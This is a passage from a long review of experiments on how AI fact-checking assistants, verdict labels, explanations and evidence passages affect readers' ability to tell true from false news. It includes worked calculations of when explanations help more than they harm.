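| True, called false | 4 | Down 12.8 points |
| False, called false | 18 | No clear change |
| False, unsure | 2 | Up 9.1 points |

Overall, discernment fell by 4.5 points among people who saw every answer, a change small enough to be due to chance. The two harmful rows account for most of it:

$$\frac{4}{20}\times 12.75+\frac{2}{20}\times 9.12\approx 3.5$$

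Unsure answers could raise belief in a false headline by making it sound plausible. A typical one began by stating that the event was possible, then added that ChatGPT had no information about it. But the evidence for this rise comes from only two headlines, so it may reflect something particular to them.

Unsure answers on true headlines did harm in another way, because they did not correct readers' main mistake, which was doubting true news. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, and nearly all the gain came from true headlines, which 15.6% more people believed. Belief in false headlines barely changed. ChatGPT was most accurate on false headlines and confirmed only three of the 20 true ones.

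The 18-point gain is less certain than it looks because DeVerna and colleagues added the human fact-checks in 2024 and compared new participants with a group from a year earlier. The fact-checks also opened with a verdict and described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable. They show how much correct, confident help can achieve, but a news-checking system would not state a verdict.

A newer model with web search avoids most of the unsure answers. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave 705 Americans a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headlines with the chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and was right about 80% to 91% of the time,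 depending on the headlines and the news outlets it could search.

In the first of two experiments, correct answers from the chatbot raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. Wrong answers lowered trust in true headlines by 0.96 and raised trust in false ones by 0.45. Wrong answers therefore shifted trust in true headlines about as much as correct ones did, but readers were somewhat less swayed when the chatbot endorsed a false headline.

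These figures give a rough idea of how far the benefit depends on accuracy. A correct answer widens the gap in trust between true and false headlines by 0.93 + 0.78, or 1.71 points, and a wrong one narrows it by 0.96 + 0.45, or 1.41. If the chatbot is right for a share *a* of headlines of each kind, and "unverifiable" answers are left out, the change in the gap is

$$\Delta = 1.71a-1.41(1-a)$$

At 90% accuracy the gap widens by 1.4 points, and at 50% by only 0.15. Below about 45% the chatbot would do harm.

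The chatbot would probably be less accurate on a new story, because He and colleagues took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbot to cite such sites where possible. Every participant used a chatbot, so no group simply rated the headlines twice for comparison, and some of the change in ratings may have come from participants guessing what the researchers expected.

"Unverifiable" answers lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, by 0.49 and 0.66 points. In the ChatGPT experiment, by contrast, unsure answers raised belief in false headlines. An explicit label with sources may discourage belief in a way that a vague "it is possible" does not. The effect on true headlines was inconsistent, as "unverifiable" lowered trust by 0.63 points in the first experiment and raised it by 0.19 in the second. A system that abstains on a true story may therefore reduce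 some readers' trust in that story.

Other experiments found that people often ignore correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects including medical diagnosis, news headlines and faked videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time. People whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong.

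Their estimates imply that AI advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when it was right and lowered it by 5.3 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the net gain is about three points. Asking a person and the AI separately, then bringing in a second person when the two disagreed, beat ordinary advice in all ten collections, by up to 6.6 points. A newsroom could work that way, but most readers checking a story at home have no second person to ask.

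### Does practice with a system make people better judges?

To test Gupta and colleagues' prediction that evidence makes people better judges of news, researchers have to take the system away and measure how well people judge new claims.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real or AI-generated, then discussed them with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and web search. The chatbot tried to persuade people who were wrong and agreed with those who were right. Participants then judged new items alone.

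Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average when people had the chatbot's help. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of that drop was on fake items. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance.

People in the study showed no sign of learning, but the evidence that the chatbot made them worse is weaker. No comparison group did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom, tiredness or harder items in later sessions could also explain the decline. Spotting an AI-generated picture is a different skill from weighing several reports of one event.

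Rani and colleagues found some exploratory evidence for leaving more of the thinking to the reader. In conversations where the chatbot asked guiding questions, people judged fake items slightly less accurately with its help but more accurately when they later judged alone. The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so some links of this size would appear by chance.

#### A trial that withheld the verdict

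*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tests the training claim most directly. Its system, also called Althea, ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and had two versions. The exploratory version let people choose what to look at, such as the publisher's record, existing fact-checks or the strongest arguments on each side, and prompted them to form a provisional judgement as they went. The summary version gave a verdict with its sources.

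A control group saw unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, which received brief guidance and searched without Althea. About ten days after the first session, participants judged five new claims without help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how many people returned.

| Group | First session | New claims, ten days later | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory version | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
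| Summary version | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |

Both versions of Althea helped readers a great deal during the first session, by almost the same amount. Ten days later, people who had used either version did no better on new claims than a control group that had only seen unrelated news. They kept some of the benefit on claims they had already checked, with both Althea groups getting about 58% right, compared with 49% for the control group.

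The exploratory version could display published fact-checks, which contain rulings, and Churina and colleagues say in their discussion that its users received a verdict after reviewing the evidence. The study therefore did not fully test leaving the judgement to readers. A system that never gave a verdict might have taught people more.

The result for people who searched on their own is striking but hard to interpret. More than half of them did not return, and those who did may have been the more able or motivated. If all 321 would otherwise have matched the control group's 61.4%, the average score of those who dropped out would have been

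$$\frac{61.4-0.458\times 77.1}{0.542}\approx 48\%$$

That is low, but possible for a task with three answer options, so drop-out could explain much of the advantage. The study took place online, so some participants may also have kept searching during the second session. One session, typically lasting about 15 minutes, is unlikely to have raised unaided accuracy by 16 points.

This result also does not show that searching alone is a safe alternative. Professional fact-checkers had already reviewed nearly all the Althea claims, unlike the articles in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, where searching increased belief in false ones.

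#### Showing the evidence first

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a trial of a milder change, showing people the evidence before the AI's answer. The researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise on ten health claims with an assistant that gave its answer first, with one that gave the evidence first, or with sources alone. A median of eight days later, 474 of them returned and judged 16 new claims using cards that summarised the evidence.

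The evidence-first group did slightly worse than the answer-first group. Its odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high, which would mean scoring about 65% instead of 70%. The uncertainty range ran from 0.62 to 1.00, so the true difference could be close to zero, but an advantage for seeing evidence first looks unlikely in this setting. Every group practised, so the trial can't show whether anyone learned anything.

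These studies provide no evidence that a few sessions with a fact-checking assistant make people better at judging news, even when the assistant withholds its verdict. Nobody has tested whether people learn from months of regular use.

### Evidence from everyday use

Many people already check claims with chatbots, but studies of this use measure what people ask and what the chatbot answers, not whether people end up with more accurate beliefs.

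Wack and Warren cite a comparison in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts that users had asked about. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 did about as well as a professional by this measure, but the measure is poor because the professionals disagreed so often. Many posts that people ask about have no agreed answer, so a trial that marks readers against one fact-checker will misjudge some readers.

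*Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X. According to Wack and Warren's account of it, users mostly ask about specific posts, and these overlap little with the posts that carry Community Notes (corrections written and rated by X's users). They also report that the answers often reach few other people. If so, an answer mostly helps or harms the person who asked, and a field trial should follow that person.

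Chatbots' accuracy also depends on how readers word their questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that leading chatbots correctly answered 88% to 96% of well-formed news questions, but only 19% to 70% of questions containing a subtle false premise. Someone who has just read a false story is likely to ask a question with a false premise, so an experiment in which researchers write every prompt can make a chatbot look more reliable than it is in use.

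### How to run a better trial

The published trials each leave out something that matters for a news-checking system. The table compares them on four points.

| Trial | Group without the system | Included the system's mistakes | Later test on new claims | Readers could decline the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Yes, with a search bar | Yes | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
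| DeVerna and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | In one group |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rani and colleagues | No | No | After two and four weeks | No |
| Churina and colleagues | Yes | A few | After ten days | No |
| *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* | Practice with sources only | No | After about eight days | No |

Most of these trials used claims that fact-checkers had already reviewed. A better trial would use new articles and pay a panel of fact-checkers to rate them, as Aslett and colleagues did. It would also keep articles the panel disagreed on, with "the evidence does not settle it" as a possible correct answer.

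**Mixing true and false items realistically.** Suppose, for illustration, that unaided readers correctly judge 70% of true items and 70% of false ones. A system that makes them more suspicious changes this to 60% of true items and 90% of false ones. Discernment rises from 40 points to 50. In a trial with equal numbers of true and false items, accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. But if only one item in ten is false, accuracy falls:

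$$0.9\times 60\%+0.1\times 90\%=63\%$$

The right mix of true and false items in a study depends on how people use the system. When users asked Grok about posts, it answered "true" about half the time, so an even split suits a tool that people use when in doubt. A browser extension that comments on every article would handle far fewer false stories. If a study reports results for true and false items separately, others can work out the effect for any mix.

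Rani and colleagues removed six of their 55 items because the chatbot got them wrong, and the assistant in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* always showed correct answers. Such trials measure how much correct help improves readers' judgement, but not how much wrong help harms it. Trials of a news-checking system should keep its mistakes, including summaries that misstate a report, searches that miss the decisive article, and several copies of one report presented as separate confirmation. They should also record how often readers notice each kind.

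When readers are tested again later, the test should use new claims, because repetition alone can make a claim seem truer. It also needs a group that had no practice, so that forgetting, tiredness and ordinary experience are not mistaken for effects of the system.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes testing people's judgement on unfamiliar topics months after practice, with no assistant available during the test. People could accept a claim, reject it or withhold judgement. For example, they might see a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement, which a test with only "true" and "false" buttons could not record.

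People can ignore a real system, so a fair test compares everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not. Comparing users with non-users is misleading. In the optional group of the ChatGPT experiment, people who opened an answer were 29 points more likely than those who left it closed to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. But offering the answers changed discernment by only 0.3 points. People had probably opened answers for headlines they were already inclined to believe.

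With about 245 people per group, that experiment measured the change in discernment to within about 5.5 points either way. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many participants, or about 1,000 per group. A three-point gain in discernment would be worth having if millions of people used the system, but most of the published trials were too small to detect one that small.

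## Should the system show reports, explain them or state a verdict?

Most of these trials compared one kind of help with no help, so they can't show which kind works best. Several researchers have compared different kinds with each other, and Facebook compared two of them on its own users in 2017.

### Facebook drops its warning flag

For about a year, Facebook put a "disputed" flag on links that at least two fact-checkers had rated false. In December 2017 it dropped the flag and put Related Articles, which could include a fact-check, beneath the post. Lyons, the product manager who announced the change in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, cited academic research suggesting that a strong image such as a red flag could make people hold a false belief more firmly, which researchers call the backfire effect.

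Facebook also had practical reasons for replacing the flag with Related Articles. The flag took three days on average to appear, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Getting Rid Of Its Fact-Checking Label*. Related Articles needed only one fact-check, which could carry a milder rating such as "mostly true". The Washington Times (2017) reported that readers had needed too many clicks to find out what the fact-checkers had said about a flagged story.

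In Facebook's tests, people shared hoaxes less often when Related Articles appeared beneath them than when they carried the flag. They clicked on the hoaxes about as often under both designs, according to a post by three Facebook researchers that Tracy quotes in *Facebook admits its original attempt to end fake news failed*.

The test was realistic because people were using their own feeds, but it measured sharing and clicking, not belief. Someone may avoid sharing a story because a fact-check would make it embarrassing, yet still half believe it. Lyons also gave no figure for the drop in shares. The new design still showed verdicts, since many of the related articles were fact-checks with a rating. Instead of Facebook's own label, readers saw a ruling by a named fact-checker and could click through to the reasons.

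Facebook had some earlier evidence for the idea. *In Related News, That Was Wrong* (Bode and Vraga, 2015) tested related stories beneath a false post. According to the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Use Facebook to Correct Misinformation on GMOs* (2016), 1,024 people saw an invented feed with a post claiming that genetically modified organisms make people sick. The related stories debunked the claim, supported it or did some of each. Debunking stories reduced the false belief among people who held it, and people who already thought the organisms were safe did not change their minds. The stories had less effect in a parallel experiment on vaccines and autism, perhaps because people had heard that argument for years and their views were settled.

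In that experiment the researchers picked the related stories, so the debunking was always accurate and on topic, which a real search can't guarantee.

Later research casts doubt on the backfire study that Facebook cited, a 2012 paper by academics in Western Australia and Michigan, according to Engadget's *Facebook swaps fake article flags for fact-checked links* (2017). Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that caused it. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated the original backfire finding, which came from a study Nyhan co-authored. Corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

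Fear of backfire is therefore a poor reason to withhold a verdict. Facebook's change may still have been sensible. Nyhan told BuzzFeed News at the time that fact-checks among related articles seemed less intrusive than flags, and so more acceptable to users.

### Passages against explanations

A wrong verdict is a more serious worry than backfire. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what happens when people read an explanation that reaches the wrong answer. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit.

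The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection whose writers use Wikipedia to make up claims meant to fool other people. One example is "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons", which is true because only Voyager 2 has been there and Neptune has 14 known moons. Si and colleagues chose claims that needed at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check.

One group saw only the claim. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, nearly 1,900 words. A third saw the claim with a short explanation that began with a verdict. It was generated by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, which was given the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw two explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw the paragraphs and the single explanation, with citations linking the two.

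People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. People took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages, so on these figures explanations look like the better choice.

GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, and the picture changes when the other 22% are counted separately.

| What people saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
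|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The rows for people who saw no explanation split the claims the same way, so they show how hard each set was. The claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were also harder for people. But on those claims, readers who saw a wrong explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help.

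Many of these readers wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything odd. They usually caught a mistake because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then placed his death in Massachusetts and his burial in the Bronx, New York.

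#### Arguing both sides

The two-sided explanations left out the verdict, which removed most of the over-reliance. Readers were right 56% of the time on claims where the single explanation was wrong, up from 35%, but their accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. Since 78% of the single explanations were right, overall accuracy works out at about 69%, a little worse than with the passages.

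Readers did worse partly because the model had to generate arguments for wrong answers. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees baseball team, ranks third for career wins with 2,326, when he ranks fifth. The explanation supporting the claim stated that Torre ranks third, and the one against it gave the correct rank. Both sounded confident, so a reader had no way to choose between them. In 42% of their comments, people said they chose the more convincing side. In another 27%, they had noticed that both sides led to the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong one.

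If the system built each side only from published reports, the model could not invent a rank for Torre, but a planted report could still contain a false one.

#### Showing both

People who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who saw the passages alone. Si and colleagues concluded that the combination brought no benefit over passages, since none of the differences was statistically significant. But if the explanations are right 78% of the time, the combined group's accuracy averages about 77%, the highest of the five groups, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real gain. The harm is clearer, because people who saw both were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong.

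In the earlier trial of fact-checking briefs, passages did no better than a search bar. The comparison group in this trial had no search bar, which probably explains why passages helped so much more.

### How often must an explanation be right?

The table makes it possible to estimate when explanations are worth having. Let *a* be the share of claims for which the explanation reaches the right verdict. Readers do better with explanations than with passages if

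$$87a+35(1-a)>79a+54(1-a)$$

An explanation gains 8 points when it is right and loses 19 when it is wrong, so the condition becomes

$$a>\frac{19}{8+19}\approx 0.70$$

Explanations therefore help readers more than passages do only if they are right more than about 70% of the time. At GPT-3.5's 78%, explanations lead by about two points. They would lead by nearly seven points at 95% and by eight with a perfect system. At 50%, passages would lead by 5.5 points.

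The calculation assumes that readers would be just as likely to accept a wrong explanation from a better system as from a worse one, which is doubtful. People who find that a system is nearly always right will probably check it less, and a better model's mistakes will be harder to spot. Both would lower the 35% and raise the threshold. On the other hand, the claims a better model still gets wrong may be so hard that passages don't help much either, which would lower the threshold.

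The figures also come from few people. Each person saw only four or five claims with a wrong explanation, so the 35% and the 54% are each based on about 70 judgements. The spread of the results allows a true gain of 3 points and a true loss of 28, which would put the threshold at 90%. It also allows a gain of 13 and a loss of 10, which would put it at 43%. The 70% suggests only that an explanation has to be right well over half the time to help readers more than it harms them.

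Current systems fall on both sides of this threshold. The GPT-5.1 chatbot in the trial by He and colleagues was right about 80% to 91% of the time on political headlines, most of which fact-checkers had covered. The small open-weight program that Pavlíček and colleagues tested got only 36% of AVeriTeC verdicts right when it had to find its own evidence. The same product could be above the threshold for a month-old hoax but below it for a new one.

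### Putting the evidence one click away

Passages can only protect people who read them, and few chatbot users follow links. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether people would look at evidence that was already on the page. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking sites. Each claim came with a small open-weight model's prediction of true or false and a percentage for the model's certainty. Participants could open two boxes to see the documents the model had used.

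One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model predicted "false" with 31% certainty. One group saw only this prediction and its certainty. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, which pointed out that the claim came from a misquotation and that the original text said a windmill at a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A third group saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed the phrases in the documents that had made the model more or less sure.

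People opened the boxes far more often than they usually click links. In the study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened neither. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked a chatbot's sources. Their own participants did not have to leave the page, which probably helped. They were also paid to do the task and could not see where the documents came from, so they could not rely on a familiar outlet's name.

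The explanations made people read less. Among those who saw only the prediction, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw explanations. But the three groups did not differ reliably in how often they followed wrong advice.

Overall, people used the model's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. These figures aren't comparable with the 35% from Si and colleagues, because these participants chose between using the prediction and doing more research. Choosing more research when the prediction was right took extra time but wasn't a mistake.

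Warren and colleagues made this choice after a small pilot. When they asked participants whether each claim was true, the participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay attention to the AI's prediction. Their result is therefore about how people treat advice, but the pilot is a hint that some readers would rather just have the documents.

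The two figures do show how well evidence lets people filter advice. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and readers behave as they did here. The share of accepted predictions that are wrong would be

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.36}{0.10\times 0.36+0.90\times 0.73}\approx 5\%$$

If 10% of the system's predictions were wrong, readers would decline to use 64% of those, but they would also have to research about 30% of all claims further, most of which the system had got right. In the experiment, half the predictions were wrong, as were about a third of those that participants accepted. People who rarely see a mistake may also become less watchful than the participants were.

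People wanted to know who had written the documents. The researchers had removed the names, so some people tried to guess a source's quality from its style, and several treated statistics as a sign of reliability. A planted report can contain statistics too, so a system that hides publishers would leave readers with a poor way to judge sources.

The certainty figure caused a similar problem. Participants used 63% of the predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had arranged the claims so that right and wrong predictions were equally likely to have a high figure, so in this experiment it could not help participants tell which predictions were right.

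### Checking an answer against its source

Readers of a news-checking system also have to judge whether its summary matches the reports. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied nearly the same task, using data extracted from articles instead of news claims. They showed 162 Americans answers that an AI had taken from three popular science articles about threatened animals. An answer might give a study's location or main finding. On average 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked the model for plausible errors, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

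One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that the keyword formula BM25 ranked highest for the answer, and the last had an explanation written by a language model.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted as correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
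| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is a calculation from the others. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, *A* is accuracy and *C* is the share of answers that people accepted, then

$$\text{share of wrong answers caught}=\frac{w+A-C}{2w}$$

The explanation group caught (0.30 + 0.808 − 0.865)/0.60, or 41%, of the errors. Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly between the three groups, because people with explanations made up for the errors they missed by accepting about 98% of the correct answers, compared with 84% for the passage group. People who saw only three paragraphs sometimes rejected a correct answer, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't fully confirm it.

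Explanations do about 14 points better than passages when the answer is right and about 40 points worse when it is wrong. By the same break-even calculation, explanations are better overall if at least 74% of the answers are right. That is close to the 70% from the claims about Wikipedia, given how different the tasks were, though some of the agreement must be luck.

The test put explanations at something of a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, whether or not it was correct, though it sometimes refused and pointed out the error. Participants were told only that a different AI would check the answer. A model told to look for mistakes would probably have caught more. Still, many products generate explanations this way, by asking a model to support what it has already written.

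The form of help made little difference for single facts such as a place name. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than people given explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given passages, but that difference could be due to chance. A reader can probably check the size of a fine from three paragraphs, but may need the whole report to check why a mayor resigned.

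Irons and colleagues explain the results by arguing that people save effort but keep thinking when the system finds the relevant text, and become less alert when it recommends a decision. This fits the figures, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a simpler explanation, that people agreed with a well-written argument.

### Labels and summaries that shift opinion

Even a one-word verdict can change how people judge a headline. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw no labels. A second saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies coverage by political leaning, and a third saw the same labels reversed. A fourth saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate.

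Liberals, moderates and conservatives all gave their highest ratings to headlines that ChatGPT labelled "accurate" and their lowest to those it labelled "inaccurate". The Ground News labels worked well when the headline matched a person's politics and poorly otherwise, and conservatives responded to them least. The numbers of likes and shares beside a headline made no reliable difference to ratings.

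The paper's title overstates one part of this, because the Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's did. The Ground News labels seem to have raised ratings for all headlines, so they may have made people more trusting without making them more discerning. The experiment shows that readers across the political spectrum will follow an AI's label, and they would presumably follow a wrong one too. It measured how accurate people thought the headlines were, so it doesn't show that the labels left them better informed.

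Summaries can change readers' opinions without giving a verdict on a claim. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms.

People who read a summary of benefits became more favourable than people who saw no summary, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and those who read a summary of harms became less favourable by about the same amount. A change of that size would move a person from the middle of the group past roughly one in ten of the others. Summaries of harms also lowered support for related policies and people's intention to act. The effects of benefit summaries on both were too small to distinguish from chance.

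A summary of harms influenced attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. Summaries of benefits shifted attitudes more among people who knew less about the topic. People checking an unfamiliar story know little about it, so they are the readers a slanted summary is most likely to sway.

Xu and colleagues wrote summaries with a deliberate slant, so their experiment doesn't show how much a typical summary changes people's attitudes. A change of attitude also isn't always a mistake, since the harms may be real.

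### Is a summary without a verdict neutral?

In an invented example, three outlets report Mayor Holt's departure in different ways. A program could write "Mayor Holt will step down on 30 June while auditors examine €400,000 in spending" or "Mayor Holt, whose spokesman blames a clerical error over road repairs, will step down on 30 June". Both sentences are accurate and neither contains a verdict, but readers of the first are more likely to conclude that Holt took the money.

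Critics can therefore argue that systems without a stated verdict still imply one through their choice of reports, the order of those reports and the verbs used to describe them. Researchers can score a stated verdict against a fact-check, and readers can disagree with it. Slant is hard to score, and readers who believe that the system takes no side have less reason to look for it.

Critics can also point out that withholding a verdict misleads readers when the matter is settled. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, readers' accuracy fell by 14 points when arguments for both sides replaced a correct verdict. A system that carefully presents two sides of a baseless rumour makes it seem more credible than it is.

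Defenders have a good reply to the first argument, that influence comes in degrees. In the study by Irons and colleagues, readers given only passages still caught four in five of the wrong answers, even though a search program had selected those passages. Readers given an explanation caught two in five. Selected texts can push readers towards an answer, but they also give readers material they can use to question it. A reader given a wrong verdict has often read nothing else to check it against.

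The reply to the second argument is weaker. A system can avoid false balance by leaving a side empty when no report takes it, but readers may not understand what an empty side means. If six independent outlets and a court record all contradict a claim, a plain statement that every source the system found contradicts it would be more useful than a tactful summary. Such a statement is close to a verdict, but it describes the evidence, and readers can count the sources.

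The case for withholding a verdict is strongest when the evidence is thin, recent or disputed, and weakest when it is plentiful and consistent. Developers can also reduce slant in the summaries by ordering reports by date instead of by the program's estimate of their importance, and by showing how many independent reports support or dispute each claim. To test for slant, they can generate two summaries of the same reports in opposite orders, show them to different groups of readers, and compare the readers' conclusions. If the groups reach different conclusions, the order is probably influencing them.

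### Which design for which reader

Someone deciding whether to share a post will rarely spend 2.5 minutes on it, so a short explanation is the realistic option, provided the system is right well over 70% of the time on stories of that kind. Where a published fact-check exists, it is better still to link to it and credit the ruling to the fact-checker. Facebook's test supports this for sharing, and in the ChatGPT trial by DeVerna and colleagues, human fact-checks raised discernment far more than the chatbot's answers did.

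For a story a few hours old, the system should show the reports without explaining them or stating a verdict. Automatic fact-checkers often give a firm verdict when the evidence is insufficient, so their explanations of breaking news may well not be accurate enough to help readers. Readers will take longer to judge the story this way, but they can still notice, for example, that three of the reports come from one agency.

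When a mistake would be expensive, the extra reading can pay for itself. Suppose a system's explanations are right 60% of the time. By the earlier formula, passages would make readers correct 2.8 points more often, at a cost of 1.5 minutes per claim. That is worthwhile if an error costs the reader more than about

$$\frac{1.5}{0.028}\approx 54\text{ minutes}$$

Moving savings or stopping a medicine because of a false report could do a reader far more harm than sharing a silly rumour usually does. The system should show the full reports to readers making such decisions. It can also explain the reports, as long as the explanation appears alongside passages from them.

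The average accuracy of one reader is a poor guide when millions of people use a system, or when everyone in a newsroom uses the same tool, because one wrong explanation can mislead many of them at once. Based on figures from Si and colleagues, if 1,000 people read the same wrong explanation, about 650 will reach the wrong conclusion, compared with about 460 if they read passages about the same claim instead. A newsroom could reduce this risk by having one editor read the reports before seeing the explanation.

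People who know little about a subject are harder to help because they gain most from an explanation but are least able to notice when it is wrong. They may also struggle to get through ten long paragraphs. Short questions with answers from named reports, like the fact-checking briefs that helped crowdworkers, seem a reasonable compromise because readers get the facts in small pieces and still have to draw their own conclusions.

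Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation for claims where the model is probably right and the raw passages where it is probably wrong. If a program could perfectly identify which of its answers were right, their readers would have been right about 80% of the time, compared with about 76% on the same calculation if they had always seen explanations. No program can do this perfectly, so the real gain would be smaller. The program would also need an accurate measure of its certainty, because readers will follow the figure even if it is wrong. Before a system shows "31% certain", its developers should check that about 31 in every 100 such predictions turn out to be right.
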